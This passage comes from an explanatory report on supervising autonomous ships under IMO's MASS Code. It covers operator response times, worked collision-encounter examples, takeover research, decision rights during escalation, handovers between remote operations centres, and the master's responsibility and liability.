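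The owner should base the time available on the encounters that leave the least time to intervene, such as when the sensors detect a small boat late in rain. Using a typical encounter would miss these cases, just as using an average response time would miss the slow operators. From here on, the example ship's 180 seconds is a high percentile of the time operators need.

### A test the software can apply under way

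Rødseth and Wennersberg express the comparison in a form that software can use while the ship is sailing. They define the operator's maximum response time, TMR, as the time the operator needs to become aware enough of the situation to control the ship safely. The response deadline, TDL, is the minimum time for which the software can reliably predict that the operator will not have to take over. The ship can safely sail autonomously only while TDL > TMR.

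This deadline differs slightly from the time available in an encounter, which starts when a person or system detects a problem. TDL is a forecast that the software must keep updating even when nothing is wrong. If the operator of the example ship needs 180 seconds, the software must always be able to look more than three minutes ahead and rule out needing help. Once it cannot, it must alert the operator, even if it can still handle the present traffic.

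The software therefore has to monitor a wider area than the envelope specifies. At the ferry crossing, the example ship may have at most five vessels within six nautical miles. An oncoming ship at 12 knots gets 1.2 nautical miles closer in 180 seconds, so the software has to track traffic out to at least 7.2 nautical miles to give the operator full warning of a sixth vessel.

Rødseth and Wennersberg use the term "constrained autonomy domain" for the conditions in which the software can both work safely and give the operator enough warning. This domain is smaller than the operational design domain, because an operator alerted only at the edge of the design domain would have no time to respond. Outside the smaller domain, they require the operator's continuous attention and set TMR to zero. The zero is a simplification, since even an attentive operator needs a moment to decide.

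Rødseth and Wennersberg give no exact value for TMR in a remote operations centre, but think it is very likely less than a minute. They base this partly on car experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough, and they assume that each operator has at most six ships and can pass complex incidents to colleagues. For a crew asleep aboard during an ocean passage, they suggest 20 minutes. If the example ship had such a crew and had to act before an oncoming 12-knot ship came within one nautical mile, its software would need to predict the encounter from nine nautical miles away. They think 20 minutes of warning may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

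Porathe, writing for the same conference in 2023, says there is no precise answer to whether a handover takes "six seconds or six minutes". An officer on the bridge who has been following the situation may need only seconds. Porathe thinks an operator ashore who has been busy with another vessel is more likely to need minutes. The two papers therefore differ on remote operators who look after several ships, and neither is based on measurements of them.

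Porathe suggests scheduling operators at different readiness levels during a shift, each level with its own maximum response time. The ship's software would adjust its behaviour to the current level. The operator of the example ship might be on a three-minute level along the open coast and a one-minute level at the ferry crossing. TMR would then be planned in advance, but somebody would still have to check that operators on the one-minute level respond within a minute.

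### Two encounters with the same operator

In each of the illustrative encounters below, the other vessel heads straight for the example ship, so the closing speed is the sum of their speeds. The operator needs 180 seconds to intervene. The time available in seconds is the distance in nautical miles between detection and the last point for action, divided by the closing speed in knots and multiplied by 3,600.

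| Encounter | Closing speed | Detected at | Action due by | Time available | Time left after 180 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming ship at 12 knots; example ship at 12 knots | 24 knots | 6 nautical miles | 1 nautical mile | 750 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Small craft at 6 knots; example ship at 12 knots | 18 knots | 1 nautical mile | 0.5 nautical miles | 100 seconds | None: 80 seconds too late |
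| Small craft at 6 knots; example ship at 4 knots | 10 knots | 1 nautical mile | 0.2 nautical miles | 288 seconds | 108 seconds |

The oncoming ship is an easy case. The example ship can start to turn while the oncoming ship is still 4.8 nautical miles away. The operator could misread the situation, start over and still act before the deadline.

The small craft moves at half the speed of the oncoming ship but leaves the operator much less time, because the sensors detect it late. By the time the operator's order takes effect, the craft is about 185 metres ahead, little more than two ship lengths, and 20 seconds from a collision. Keeping the operator at the desk would save 30 seconds, but the order would still come 50 seconds after the deadline. The operator therefore cannot be the safeguard in this encounter, even if the ship's certificate makes them responsible for supervising collision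 avoidance.

At 4 knots the operator has enough time again, because the vessels approach each other more slowly and the example ship needs less room to get clear, so it can act later. The slower approach alone would not be enough, because if the ship still had to act by half a mile, the operator would have exactly the 180 seconds needed, and the test requires more than that. The owner would therefore have to show in trials that the ship can get clear within 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres), which is not safe to assume because a rudder has less effect at low speed.

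### Letting the software act, slowing down or seeing further

The owner can respond to a failed test by letting the software act on its own in that encounter. The operator may still watch, but the risk assessment should no longer count the operator as a safeguard. The owner then needs stronger evidence that the software avoids small craft, because nobody can correct it in time. A late order could even do harm. If the software has already begun turning to starboard, an operator who orders a turn to port after three minutes may steer the ship back towards the boat.

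Software can also act provisionally to give the operator more time. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested a system for the interval between an alert and a human takeover. It uses a vision-language model, an AI that interprets images and text together, to recognise hazards such as a fire or a flag warning of divers. The model then selects one cautious manoeuvre from paths that other software has checked for open water, or keeps the vessel in position. The operator can override it immediately with a joystick.

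Christensen and colleagues tested models on 40 harbour scenes and found that those answering in under 10 seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower models. Ten seconds is well within the 100 seconds available in the small-craft example. They also ran the whole sequence on the water, from the alert through the manoeuvre to the handover to the operator. Their results show that a model can choose a manoeuvre quickly enough, but 40 scenes and a field run are too few to establish how often it would choose badly.

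Slowing down gives the operator time to intervene, but the ship must already be slow when it detects the boat. If it starts braking from 12 knots only on detection, it loses much of the time that a lower speed would have provided. The owner therefore needs a speed limit in the envelope for waters where small craft are common. This limit costs money because passages take longer. A stretch of six nautical miles takes 90 minutes at 4 knots, compared with 30 minutes at 12 knots.

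A moderate reduction in speed may not be enough. In mist, the example ship's envelope allows it to continue along the open coast at 8 knots with visibility as low as one nautical mile. If the ship detects the same small craft at one mile and has to act before it is half a mile away, the operator has 129 seconds, which is again too little time. The 8-knot limit would pass only if the ship could safely wait until the boat was less than 0.3 nautical miles away. Otherwise, the owner has to lower the limit or rely on the software.

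A ship that can detect other vessels from further away can keep its speed. The detection distance must exceed the action distance plus the distance the vessels close while the operator responds. With the ship travelling at 12 knots and the small craft approaching at 6, the minimum is 0.5 plus 0.9, or 1.4 nautical miles. An extra minute of margin raises it to 1.7. Longer-range detection can also be combined with a lower speed, since slowing to 8 knots reduces the minimum from 1.4 to 1.2.

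Better cameras or radar, or shore sensors at a fixed ferry crossing, could provide the extra distance. The sensors have to detect the boat at that longer distance in the worst conditions the envelope permits. The software also has to recognise the boat as a hazard at that distance, because the operator gains no extra time if the software classifies a faint radar echo as a wave.

### What researchers have measured

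An owner would need evidence to replace the invented 180 seconds with a real figure, and little is available. Christensen and colleagues cite first experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. This is a reason not to assume an instant response, but it gives little indication of how long the slowest takeovers last.

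Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested a situation closer to the example ship's. They asked 32 people to supervise simulated vessels. They compared navigators with gamers, 5 minutes of passive monitoring with 30, one vessel with three, 20 seconds to deal with a critical event with 60, and working with a decision-support system with working without one. Each participant handled one event that the automation detected and handed over, and another that the participant had to detect before taking control.

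Participants performed worse when they had less time, supervised three vessels or had no decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better as a group. The length of monitoring affected how bored participants were but had only minor effects on their performance.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) appears to use data from the same experiment. The participants, 16 experienced navigators and 16 gamers, worked with a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an autonomous passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Cheng and colleagues built a Bayesian network, which models how each condition changes the probability of an error. Available time had the largest effect on takeovers, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator received advance warning. Boredom had a significant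 effect only in combination with available time.

These results support treating time as a central design question, but an owner cannot use them to work out how long a supervisor needs. The experimenters compared performance when people had 20 or 60 seconds, and did not measure how long people take without a time limit. Five conditions with two settings each give 32 combinations, with an average of one participant for each. That can be enough to detect a large effect, but not to estimate the slowest 1 or 5% of responses. A ferry on a canal also handles differently from an 80-metre ship at 12 knots.

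The finding on boredom needs particular caution because thirty minutes is only an eighth of a traditional four-hour watch. People who volunteer for an experiment also probably expect something to happen, whereas an operator on a fourth quiet night in a row has good reason not to. The experiment cannot show how quickly that operator would respond, which is worth testing because Cheng and colleagues found a link between boredom and available time.

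In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 master mariners, officers qualified to command ships, about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They argued that, to the master, a ship under a junior officer resembles an autonomous one because it runs without the master until something goes wrong, and then the master has to understand the situation quickly.

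The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

The emergency answers show why an average is a poor basis for design. The average was 2.9 minutes (174 seconds), close to the example ship's 180 seconds, but nine of the 47 masters gave a time of five minutes. A limit set at the average would have been too short for at least those nine. The example ship travels a nautical mile in five minutes.

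Wróbel and colleagues also asked masters about particular incidents. In their most recent call, masters remembered taking an average of 3.2 minutes and having 10.3 available. In their most stressful call, they remembered taking an average of 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 available. These averages suggest a comfortable margin, but they do not show how many masters arrived too late, because a few calls with plenty of time could offset several with almost none.

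The masters' answers about communication may matter more for ships with nobody aboard. In the most stressful incidents, 27 of 37 masters rated the handover from the junior officer as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective, and 11 rated them as ineffective. A remote operator taking over the example ship has no officer aboard to explain what has happened, so the operator may take longer to understand the situation than these masters did, despite having a shorter walk.

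Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the survey has clear limits. The masters relied on memory, a sample of 47 cannot represent the world's ship captains, and the times include the master's journey to the bridge. The results are a better guide to an operator on call in another room than to one sitting at a screen. They also don't show how attention fades during a watch, because the masters were not on watch when they were called.

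### How much time is "ample"?

In paragraph 8.7.4 of Part II of the MASS Code, IMO recommends giving crew and remote operators "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, take charge, and then control or supervise each function as the concept of operations describes. IMO does not set a figure, percentile or margin for this time.

The case of the oncoming ship passes on any reasonable reading of "ample", because the operator has more than four times as much time as needed. The case of the small craft at 12 knots clearly fails. The same boat with the ship at 4 knots is harder to judge, because 288 seconds are enough for an operator who needs 180, but a surveyor could fairly ask whether a margin of 108 seconds is ample. Elsewhere in the Code, IMO uses the phrase "sufficient time" for a master taking command or an operator starting a watch. If the difference in wording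 is deliberate, "ample" means more than just enough. Those changes of command and watch are also easier to provide for, since the owner can schedule an overlap between two people but can't schedule an encounter with an unexpected boat.

Because of the reference to the concept of operations, the owner could write in that document that software alone avoids small craft at short range, and then argue that the operator has ample time for every task the document assigns to a person. This is honest if the document says so plainly and the software has passed the necessary tests. It is a problem if the same document also lists the operator's veto as a safeguard against hitting small craft.

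There is a good case for leaving the figure to each approval. A ship with a sleeping crew, a ship with an operator at a desk and a ferry on a canal need very different amounts of time, so one number would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Owners might also design only to the legal minimum when their route called for more. Under the Code, the submitter and the administration agree on evaluation criteria for the particular ship, so they can choose a figure that fits its route and its remote operations centre. Seafarers already work without a fixed figure under COLREG, which, as Porathe points out, calls for action "in ample time".

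COLREG's wording, however, is meant for an officer who can judge the situation on the spot. People who use the Code to design and approve a ship do so months before it meets another vessel, so they need a requirement they can calculate. Without a common minimum, one administration might accept an average from a handful of trials while another demands the 99th percentile. Owners can choose where to register their ships, but the people in the small craft have no say in that choice. A common minimum would also give administrations with little experience of autonomous ships something to check an owner's claims against.

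The evidence is too thin to support a single minimum time for all ships. Experiments with 20-second and 60-second limits on a virtual ferry and the recollections of 47 masters cannot establish how much time a container ship's supervisor needs. A common method would be easier to justify. IMO could ask every owner to state the time needed at a fixed percentile, measured over complete takeovers, and compare it with the time available in the most demanding encounter permitted by the envelope. It could also require a minimum margin between the two times. Each ship would still have its own figures, but a surveyor could compare them with those of other ships.

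The figures would also need rechecking when the operation changes. For example, according to IMO's Code, if an administration has approved a centre's operators for one ship and the owner adds a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need to be reviewed. The 180 seconds for the example ship are based on an operator with nothing else to attend to.

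## Assigning authority along the escalation chain

An operator with enough time to prevent a collision may still fail to if nobody has decided whether the operator is allowed to act alone. On a conventional ship, most of these decisions follow custom. The officer on watch steers and calls the master when worried, and the master takes over by saying so on the bridge. On the example ship, software steers, the operator is ashore, and the master may be in another room or another town. The owner therefore has to write down who may decide at each stage of a worsening situation, and who steps in if that person does not answer.

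Ramidi (2026), in *The MASS Code*, recommends mapping decision rights for every critical function. The map would show who may change the voyage plan, override the software, declare a communications emergency or authorise operation in a degraded mode. Without one, Ramidi warns, an accident investigation can turn into a dispute over system boundaries and contract wording.

### Six steps at the ferry crossing

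Suppose the example ship reaches the ferry crossing at 15:00. One operator is watching only this ship, and the master is on call in the same centre. The software turns the ship slightly to pass behind a ferry. A second ferry then leaves its pier, bringing the number of vessels within six nautical miles to five, the most the envelope allows. The software finds two safe ways past the second ferry, slowing to 8 knots or swinging wide of the approved route, and prompts the operator, who chooses to slow down.

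At 15:12 the operator notices a rowing boat that the software has not marked, and takes over the steering. Three minutes later the rudder stops responding. The master takes charge and the ship stops and tries to hold its position, which is its fallback state for this fault. By 15:25 the current is carrying the ship towards shallow water.

| Event | Who may decide | Who must be told | If nobody answers | Record |
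|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00: software turns to pass behind a ferry | Software, unless the operator cancels the turn during the countdown | Operator | The turn goes ahead | Sensor data, plan, countdown and turn |
| 15:06: software reports that traffic has reached the limit | Software carries on; the operator may slow the ship or take over | Operator, who acknowledges the alert; master, who sees it too | The alert goes to a second operator after 30 seconds | Alert, with the name of whoever acknowledged it and the time |
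| 15:08: software asks whether to slow down or leave the approved route | The operator may slow the ship; only the master may change the voyage plan | Operator and master | The ship slows at once and enters a fallback state after three minutes | Options, answer, name and time |
| 15:12: operator overrides the software and steers | Operator, without asking anyone | Master, once the ship is clear of the boat | The operator keeps steering while a colleague calls the relief master | Takeover, each order and the ship's response |
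| 15:15: rudder fails and the master takes charge | Master | Operator, relief master, company's duty manager and nearby vessels | The relief master takes command after one minute; until then the operator follows the emergency checklist | Alarm, time the master took charge, orders and voice recording |
| 15:25: ship drifts and the master starts the contingency plan | Master, for the ship; coastguard and other authorities, within their own powers | Coastguard, vessel traffic service, tug company and flag administration | The operator makes the distress call and works down the contact list | Calls, orders and positions, saved ashore as well as aboard |

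The owner chooses the time limits and the relief master. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* provides the framework for these choices, including clear lines of authority, but the form for the ship's record has no column for what happens when a supervisor does not answer.

Silence means something different at each step. At the first, it counts as consent. At the second, the software can carry on because the ship is still within its limits, but an unacknowledged alert may mean nobody is watching. It is better to find that out at 15:06 than at 15:08, when the software needs an answer. The 15:08 question therefore comes with a default that is safe for the time being.

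Under the Code, the master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times, but only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge or silence the alerts for it. This prevents the master from clearing an alarm that the operator has not yet seen. It also means that a master who has seen an alert has not necessarily taken charge, so the owner needs to provide a set phrase or a button that the master uses to take charge.

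The adopted wording does not always make clear who has which job. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), the working group's chair and IMO's secretariat reviewed the draft for inconsistent terms. The final text still refers to a "remote operator", a "human operator" and "the operator responsible for the MASS", and defines only the first. An owner should use one title for each job and name the person assigned to it for every watch.

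### Leaving the planned route

The master approves the voyage plan and any change to it, which includes checking that they are correct. The software should also alert the master when circumstances require a deviation from the plan. However, nearly every turn to avoid a collision takes the ship off its planned track, so applying the approval rule strictly could turn human-on-the-loop collision avoidance back into human-in-the-loop control.

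IMO deals with most of this by letting the ship deviate within limits set in advance. The owner might allow half a nautical mile on either side of the track. A 40-degree turn at 12 knots, like the one in the starboard crossing, uses up that allowance in just under four minutes. The owner also has to decide what happens if, by then, the ship is still not clear of the other vessel and the master has not answered.

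The sensible reading is that a temporary departure from the track does not change the plan. The software alerts the master, keeps avoiding the other vessel because COLREG applies whether or not the master has replied, and then returns to the track. It must wait for approval before taking a different route to the next waypoint. The Code does not state this distinction explicitly, so the owner should include it in the concept of operations, along with the depth of water on either side of the allowed corridor.

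### Overriding without permission

At 15:12 the operator should not have to consult anyone. Suppose the operator took the full 180 seconds and the master then took another 2.9 minutes, the average time that masters in Wróbel and colleagues' study estimated for an emergency. Even at 8 knots, the ship would travel about 0.8 nautical miles before anyone acted, so if the rowing boat were half a mile ahead, the ship would hit it before the master's approval arrived.

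IMO defines overriding as taking over control of functions or systems that are under autonomous or remote operation. An operator who cancels one turn but leaves the software steering has therefore vetoed the turn without overriding the system. Because the definition includes remote operation, a master who disagrees with an operator's steering can also override the operator, and the centre needs a procedure for that as well.

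The Code requires the means of override to be simple, independent and immediate. Independence matters most when the software malfunctions. If the operator's steering orders pass through the collision-avoidance program, a frozen program blocks them. A separate route to the rudder solves that problem, but both routes may still depend on the same communications link, and "immediately" can only mean as soon as the order reaches the ship. Neither route helps if the rudder has failed, so the escalation chain continues past this step.

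The owner also has to specify how control returns to the software. The concept of operations should already contain criteria for changing modes, and it needs a separate entry for overrides. If the software resumed steering whenever the operator let go of the joystick, it might turn back towards the same rowing boat. The operator should instead have to hand control back deliberately, after checking what the software now plans to do.

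| Decision | Who may take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Change the voyage plan | Master | The master has checked the new plan |
| Slow, stop or steer the ship | Operator on watch or master | None beforehand; the operator tells the master afterwards |
| Return control to the software | Operator on watch | The ship is within its limits and the operator has seen the next planned manoeuvre |
| Continue in a degraded state | Operator on watch, if the state is on the approved list; otherwise master | The ship as a whole is still within its envelope |
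| Declare a communications emergency | Operator, master or the ship's own software | The software acts after a set period without contact |
| Cut off a centre that intruders have entered | Named security officer outside that centre | Another centre or a fallback state is ready |

This second table lists the answers to Ramidi's four questions and two additional ones for the example ship. The software must be able to declare a communications emergency because people ashore cannot notify the ship of a lost link.

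### The master takes charge

A human master should be responsible for an autonomous ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene when necessary. A voyage may have several masters, but only one at a time. When an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. IMO does not define "dedicated", but the word most naturally means that these people have no other ship to look after during the emergency.

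The master can take charge without taking the controls. At 15:15 the operator has been steering for three minutes and knows where the rowing boat is, so the master would usually do better to make the decisions and leave the operator at the desk, as masters often do on a crewed bridge. The log should then record who is giving the orders and who is carrying them out.

An absent master is harder to replace. The IMO Code has no rule on who takes over from a master who does not answer, and a new master is supposed to be fully familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility, which nobody can achieve in the one minute the table allows. The relief master therefore has to be named and briefed at the start of each watch, and the written procedure has to state when command passes so that two people never both believe they are the master.

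The Code calls for contingency plans for situations that a ship's predefined fallback state cannot handle, such as the one the example ship is in by 15:25. Responders should base their actions on those plans, adjusting them as needed, and the necessary data should be available at every location involved. Firefighters and other outside responders need a way to reach both the ship and the centre. An owner can easily test much of this by asking the local coastguard which number it would call if it saw the ship drifting, and the plan is not ready if that number belongs to a sales office.

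When the people supervising a ship move ashore, the record has to be moved there as well. In IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the International Association of Classification Societies proposed deleting a draft provision on records from the navigation chapter because they considered other provisions sufficient. The provision would have required an autonomous navigation system's records to meet the standard of a ship's voyage data recorder, the maritime equivalent of an aircraft's black box. The adopted chapter has no such provision, but the rules on voyage data recorders apply to every ship under the Code.

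The recorder on a crewed ship picks up conversation on the bridge, but the example ship has no bridge conversation to record because its operator and master talk in the centre or by telephone. The Code calls for tamper-proof storage of data at the centre, taking the recorder rules into account, but does not mention voices. The owner should record them anyway, because an investigator may otherwise be able to reconstruct every movement of the rudder without learning who ordered it.

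### Authority, responsibility and the ability to act

Effective supervision requires authority, responsibility and practical ability. Authority is the right to decide, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. Practical ability means having the information, the controls, a working link and enough time. A master on a conventional bridge usually has all three.

Even on a crewed ship, the person responsible may not be the person at the controls. A sleeping master remains responsible while the officer on watch has the controls. However, the master can walk to the bridge, look out and take over, and both work for the same company on the same ship. A master ashore depends on a communications link and the ship's sensors to see the situation and take over, and may be dealing with an operator employed by somebody else.

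A joint group of IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees agreed in May 2024 that a master can delegate certain tasks but not the overriding responsibility and authority (*Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2024). When the safety committee completed the Code two years later, it saw no need for separate provisions on delegation at that stage. The owner therefore has to work out which tasks can pass to an operator. Steering and acknowledging alerts clearly can, but approving the voyage plan should stay with the master because the Code specifically requires the master's approval.

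### A handover that goes wrong

The example ship sails between two countries. Suppose the owner uses Centre A for the first half of the route and Centre B, a contractor's centre across the border, for the second half. Both must be on the ship's list of approved centres, and each needs its own certificate for this ship.

IMO treats the transfer of operation separately from the transfer of command. When operation moves, the necessary information must reach the new centre, the ship must stay under control throughout, and it should not be possible to control the ship from two places at once. It should be clear ashore and aboard which location has control. Before command moves to or between centres, the new master needs enough time to understand the situation. No provision requires the two transfers to happen at the same time, so operation can move before or after command.

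| Time | Event | Who is the master | Who can steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Centre B starts receiving the ship's data | Master A | Centre A |
| 10:00 | Master A hands over command by telephone, as scheduled | Master B | Centre A |
| 10:01 | The switch of control fails and a small boat appears ahead | Master B | Centre A |
| 10:04 | A second attempt to switch control succeeds | Master B | Centre B |

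The ship covers 0.8 nautical miles between 10:00 and 10:04. During that time, Master B has the authority to order a turn and would be responsible for a collision, but cannot move the rudder. The operator at Centre A can move it but takes orders from Master A, who is no longer in command. The rule against control from two places stops the centres from sending conflicting orders, but here it also prevents Master B from steering the ship. Master B can intervene only by telephoning Centre A and persuading an operator who doesn't know them to make the turn.

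Switching control first would reverse the problem, making Master A responsible for steering by a contractor's operator in another country. The owner can shorten the gap by making the transfer of command depend on a successful transfer of control. Master B first confirms that they understand the traffic and have reviewed the voyage plan, which Master A approved but Master B will be responsible for. Centre A then releases control, the ship confirms that Centre B has it, and the operator there makes a small change of speed to check. Master B takes command only after this check, and both centres log the time.

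Master A is still responsible during the few seconds of the check, so the contract should require Centre B's operator to follow Master A's orders until command passes. If the check fails, control returns to Centre A. The handover should take place where traffic is light, and either master should be able to postpone it. At 12 knots, a 10-minute delay moves the handover two nautical miles along the route, so the owner needs to choose a stretch long enough to allow for delays.

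A planned handover depends on both centres working, but the Code also covers a centre whose security has failed. A separate mechanism should isolate that centre, after which the ship either enters a fallback state or accepts control from another location named in the security plan. Nobody may reconnect the isolated centre until its security has been restored and checked. These provisions settle where control goes but do not mention command. If Master A is in the isolated centre, they remain master until someone else takes over, even though they cannot reach the ship. The security plan should therefore name the next master as well as the next location.

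Command can also change hands too often. In the 2024 joint group, some delegates worried that repeated changes of master over short watches would make it harder to exercise the role properly, although ferry companies commonly work this way. But a ferry master takes over on a bridge with a view of the water, while a remote master who serves eight hours of a 20-hour passage may never see the ship and relies on what the previous master chose to pass on.

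### When somebody goes aboard

The master may work from a remote operations centre only while no one is aboard the ship. If crew or other persons are aboard, the master should be on the ship to ensure their safety. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the safety committee expressly reaffirmed this rule when it completed the Code.

If the link fails during a fire, people aboard need someone with them who has the authority to order them into a lifeboat. One suggestion in the 2024 joint group was that a person aboard with a master's qualifications could take on the master's tasks until the link returned. Others thought that qualifications alone would not determine whether someone could take on the role. The adopted rule avoids a change of command during an emergency, but it has a drawback.

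For the example ship, even a short visit by a technician requires a master to go too. The same applies in any harbour where a pilot has to board, since a pilot counts as a person aboard. The owner can plan for these visits by sending a qualified master out on the same boat. Command would then pass from the centre to the ship, the only direction that the Code's provision on handover time does not mention. The new master needs the briefing just as much, so the procedure should include it.

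Assigning authority is hard during a rescue. Under the Code, the master needs a plan for helping people in distress, and survivors brought aboard should have somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the remote operations centre. But once the example ship picks up two people from a capsized dinghy, it has people aboard and no master with them, and IMO made no exception for rescues. The duty to assist people in danger at sea, which also appears in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), has to come first, because the alternative is leaving them in the water. The owner's rescue plan should then cover how a master will reach the ship, or how a lifeboat will take the survivors off.

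### Can one master serve several ships?

The Code neither allows nor forbids one master to be responsible for several ships. It allows only one responsible master per ship but does not limit the number of ships per master. IMO clearly expects a centre to run several ships, since it asks for a separate minimum-staffing document for each ship and a joint plan covering all of them.

The joint group had been more explicit in April 2023, when it accepted that a master could be responsible for several ships at the same time "under certain conditions" and invited the committees to work out the conditions, according to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*. The adopted Code contains neither the permission nor the conditions. An owner who wants one master for two ships would have to persuade the administration of each ship's flag state.

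Other provisions make it difficult for one master to command two ships. The master has to be able to take control in an emergency, and both ships can have emergencies at once, particularly if the same storm or software fault affects them. If a technician boards the first ship, its master has to go aboard too and can hardly command the second from there. A shared master is therefore plausible only if a briefed relief master can take over one of the ships at short notice. The owner would then be paying for two masters and would save less than planned. The number of ships an operator can watch is a separate question, because operators can pass a ship to a colleague without a change of command.

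### Answering for software the master cannot inspect

The most serious objection to these rules is that they can hold a person responsible for something they cannot check. The master of the example ship is responsible for its safe operation at all times, including when software chooses the turns. The master did not write the software, cannot read it and may not know if the supplier has recently changed it. If the software mistakes a rowing boat for a wave, the person whose name is in the log is an obvious target for blame.

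Masters are responsible for using radar competently and within its limits, even though they don't inspect its inner workings. Defenders of the rules can fairly cite this precedent, but a master on a bridge can also check the radar by looking out of the window. A master ashore sees the water through the ship's own sensors, often on a display from the company that supplied the navigation software. Giving that master camera and radar images that the software has not filtered would restore part of the check.

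Under the Code, organisations that develop, deploy or operate the software should also have mechanisms to ensure accountability, and an auditor should be able to examine the software and trace it to them. Staff should have an appropriate understanding of how the technology works, and operators should be able to verify the software's behaviour at any time. These duties make it harder for a supplier to refuse to give an investigator records of how its program classified the rowing boat.

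These duties are weaker than the master's in one respect. A ship has one named master at a time, but developers, deployers and operators share the duty to ensure accountability, and nothing divides it among them. The owner has to divide it by contract. The contract for the example ship should give investigators access to the software's records and require the supplier to notify the master before any update. It should also let the master refuse to sail with an unfamiliar version. The Code gives some support for this, since certain software updates can trigger an additional survey of the ship.

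It seems reasonable to hold masters responsible for failures they could have recognised and prevented, such as ignoring an alert or continuing in fog that exceeds the ship's limits. It is much less reasonable to blame them for a hidden fault in a program that had passed every approval test. IMO does not make this distinction in the Code, so national courts may have to make it using the logs and contracts.

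### Pressure not to intervene

A second objection is that people who can override the software may hesitate to do so. Slowing from 12 to 8 knots over six nautical miles adds 15 minutes to the voyage. If the rowing boat was well clear, the delay looks like a mistake, whereas an operator who does nothing keeps a clean record unless there is an accident. People who work ashore are also closer to the managers who track arrival times, and easier for them to telephone.

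The traditional protection is the master's overriding authority. SOLAS forbids owners, charterers and operating companies from preventing or restricting any decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety. Under the Code, the company's safety management system (its written procedures for running ships safely) should preserve this principle and take into account the emotional pressure and stress on the people involved.

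That protection covers the master, but the operator is the person most likely to override the software. An operator who has to justify each intervention to a manager has less freedom than the table of decision rights suggests. The master can help by issuing standing orders for operators to slow down or take over whenever they are in doubt. The company can also state that it will not discipline anyone for an unnecessary override made in good faith. Asking for an explanation afterwards is still useful because it may reveal a software fault, but the explanation should go to safety staff, not to the people who schedule the ship.

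Contractors complicate this further because a separate company may run a remote operations centre under its own safety management system, which has to supplement the shipowner's. If the owner of the example ship pays Centre B a bonus for punctual arrivals, the contractor's operators may feel pressure that the ship's own procedures don't mention. A surveyor checking whether operators are free to intervene should therefore read the payment terms too.

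### What states still disagree about

The Code specifies who is responsible for running the ship safely, but not who is liable for damage if, for example, the ship sinks a boat. According to IMO's report of the final session, one state wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Under strict liability, the injured party does not have to prove fault. The adopted preamble does not mention strict liability.

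A good argument for making the shipowner strictly liable is that the owner of the rowing boat has little chance of proving whether the operator, the master or the software supplier made the decisive error, while the shipowner holds the logs and can buy insurance. The main argument against it is that the owner of an autonomous ship would face a heavier burden than the owner of a crewed ship that caused the same damage, and some delegations were already worried about unintended barriers to new technology. Strict liability could also leave suppliers with little reason to improve their software, unless the shipowner can recover the money from them.

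Friedman raises a related problem with pollution. UNCLOS treats pollution as something humans cause, so some of its obligations might not cover a spill resulting purely from an autonomous system's decision. Friedman acknowledges that states must prevent pollution from vessels in any case, and that keeping humans in their roles might help resolve the problem. The rule that every ship has a human master narrows the gap further, because a person is always in charge.

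Which states can prosecute someone over a collision depends on where it happens. For collisions on the high seas, UNCLOS allows only the flag state or the person's own state to prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". An operator employed by a contractor may or may not fit that description. If the operator does, the country where they were working could not prosecute them unless it was also the flag state or their own state. Much of the example ship's coastal route is likely to lie within territorial waters, where this restriction does not apply.

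Supervising a foreign centre is a problem on any route. Flag states must exercise effective control over their ships, including the master and crew, but they cannot simply send inspectors into an office in another country. IMO's legal committee concluded that the two states would need suitable arrangements with each other. One delegation in the 2024 joint group argued that a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory, but the group took the matter no further. Before signing a contract with Centre B, the owner of the example ship should therefore ask the flag administration how it will inspect the centre.

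Delegates also disagreed about whether a remote operations centre can count as part of the ship's bridge. The answer affects whether an operator ashore can legally keep a watch under STCW, whose drafters expected watchkeepers to be on the bridge or somewhere directly connected to it. One delegation thought there was too little experience to decide. The adopted text leaves the decision to each flag state's administration, so two flag states could treat the same centre differently.

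Another dispute was over who should issue provisional certificates for ships still being tested, the flag state or the coastal state whose waters they would use. The final text gives the job to the administration, which under SOLAS means the flag state. That may not satisfy every coastal state, since at least one reasserted its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

Delegates asked for the roles of the master and the remote operations centre to be assessed carefully while the code is voluntary. Several also thought it unrealistic for a binding code to enter into force in 2032 and suggested 2036 instead. Until the binding code takes effect, owners have to get any firm answer on delegation, shared masters or foreign centres from the flag administration, and should ask for it in writing.

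## Choosing what the ship does when nobody responds

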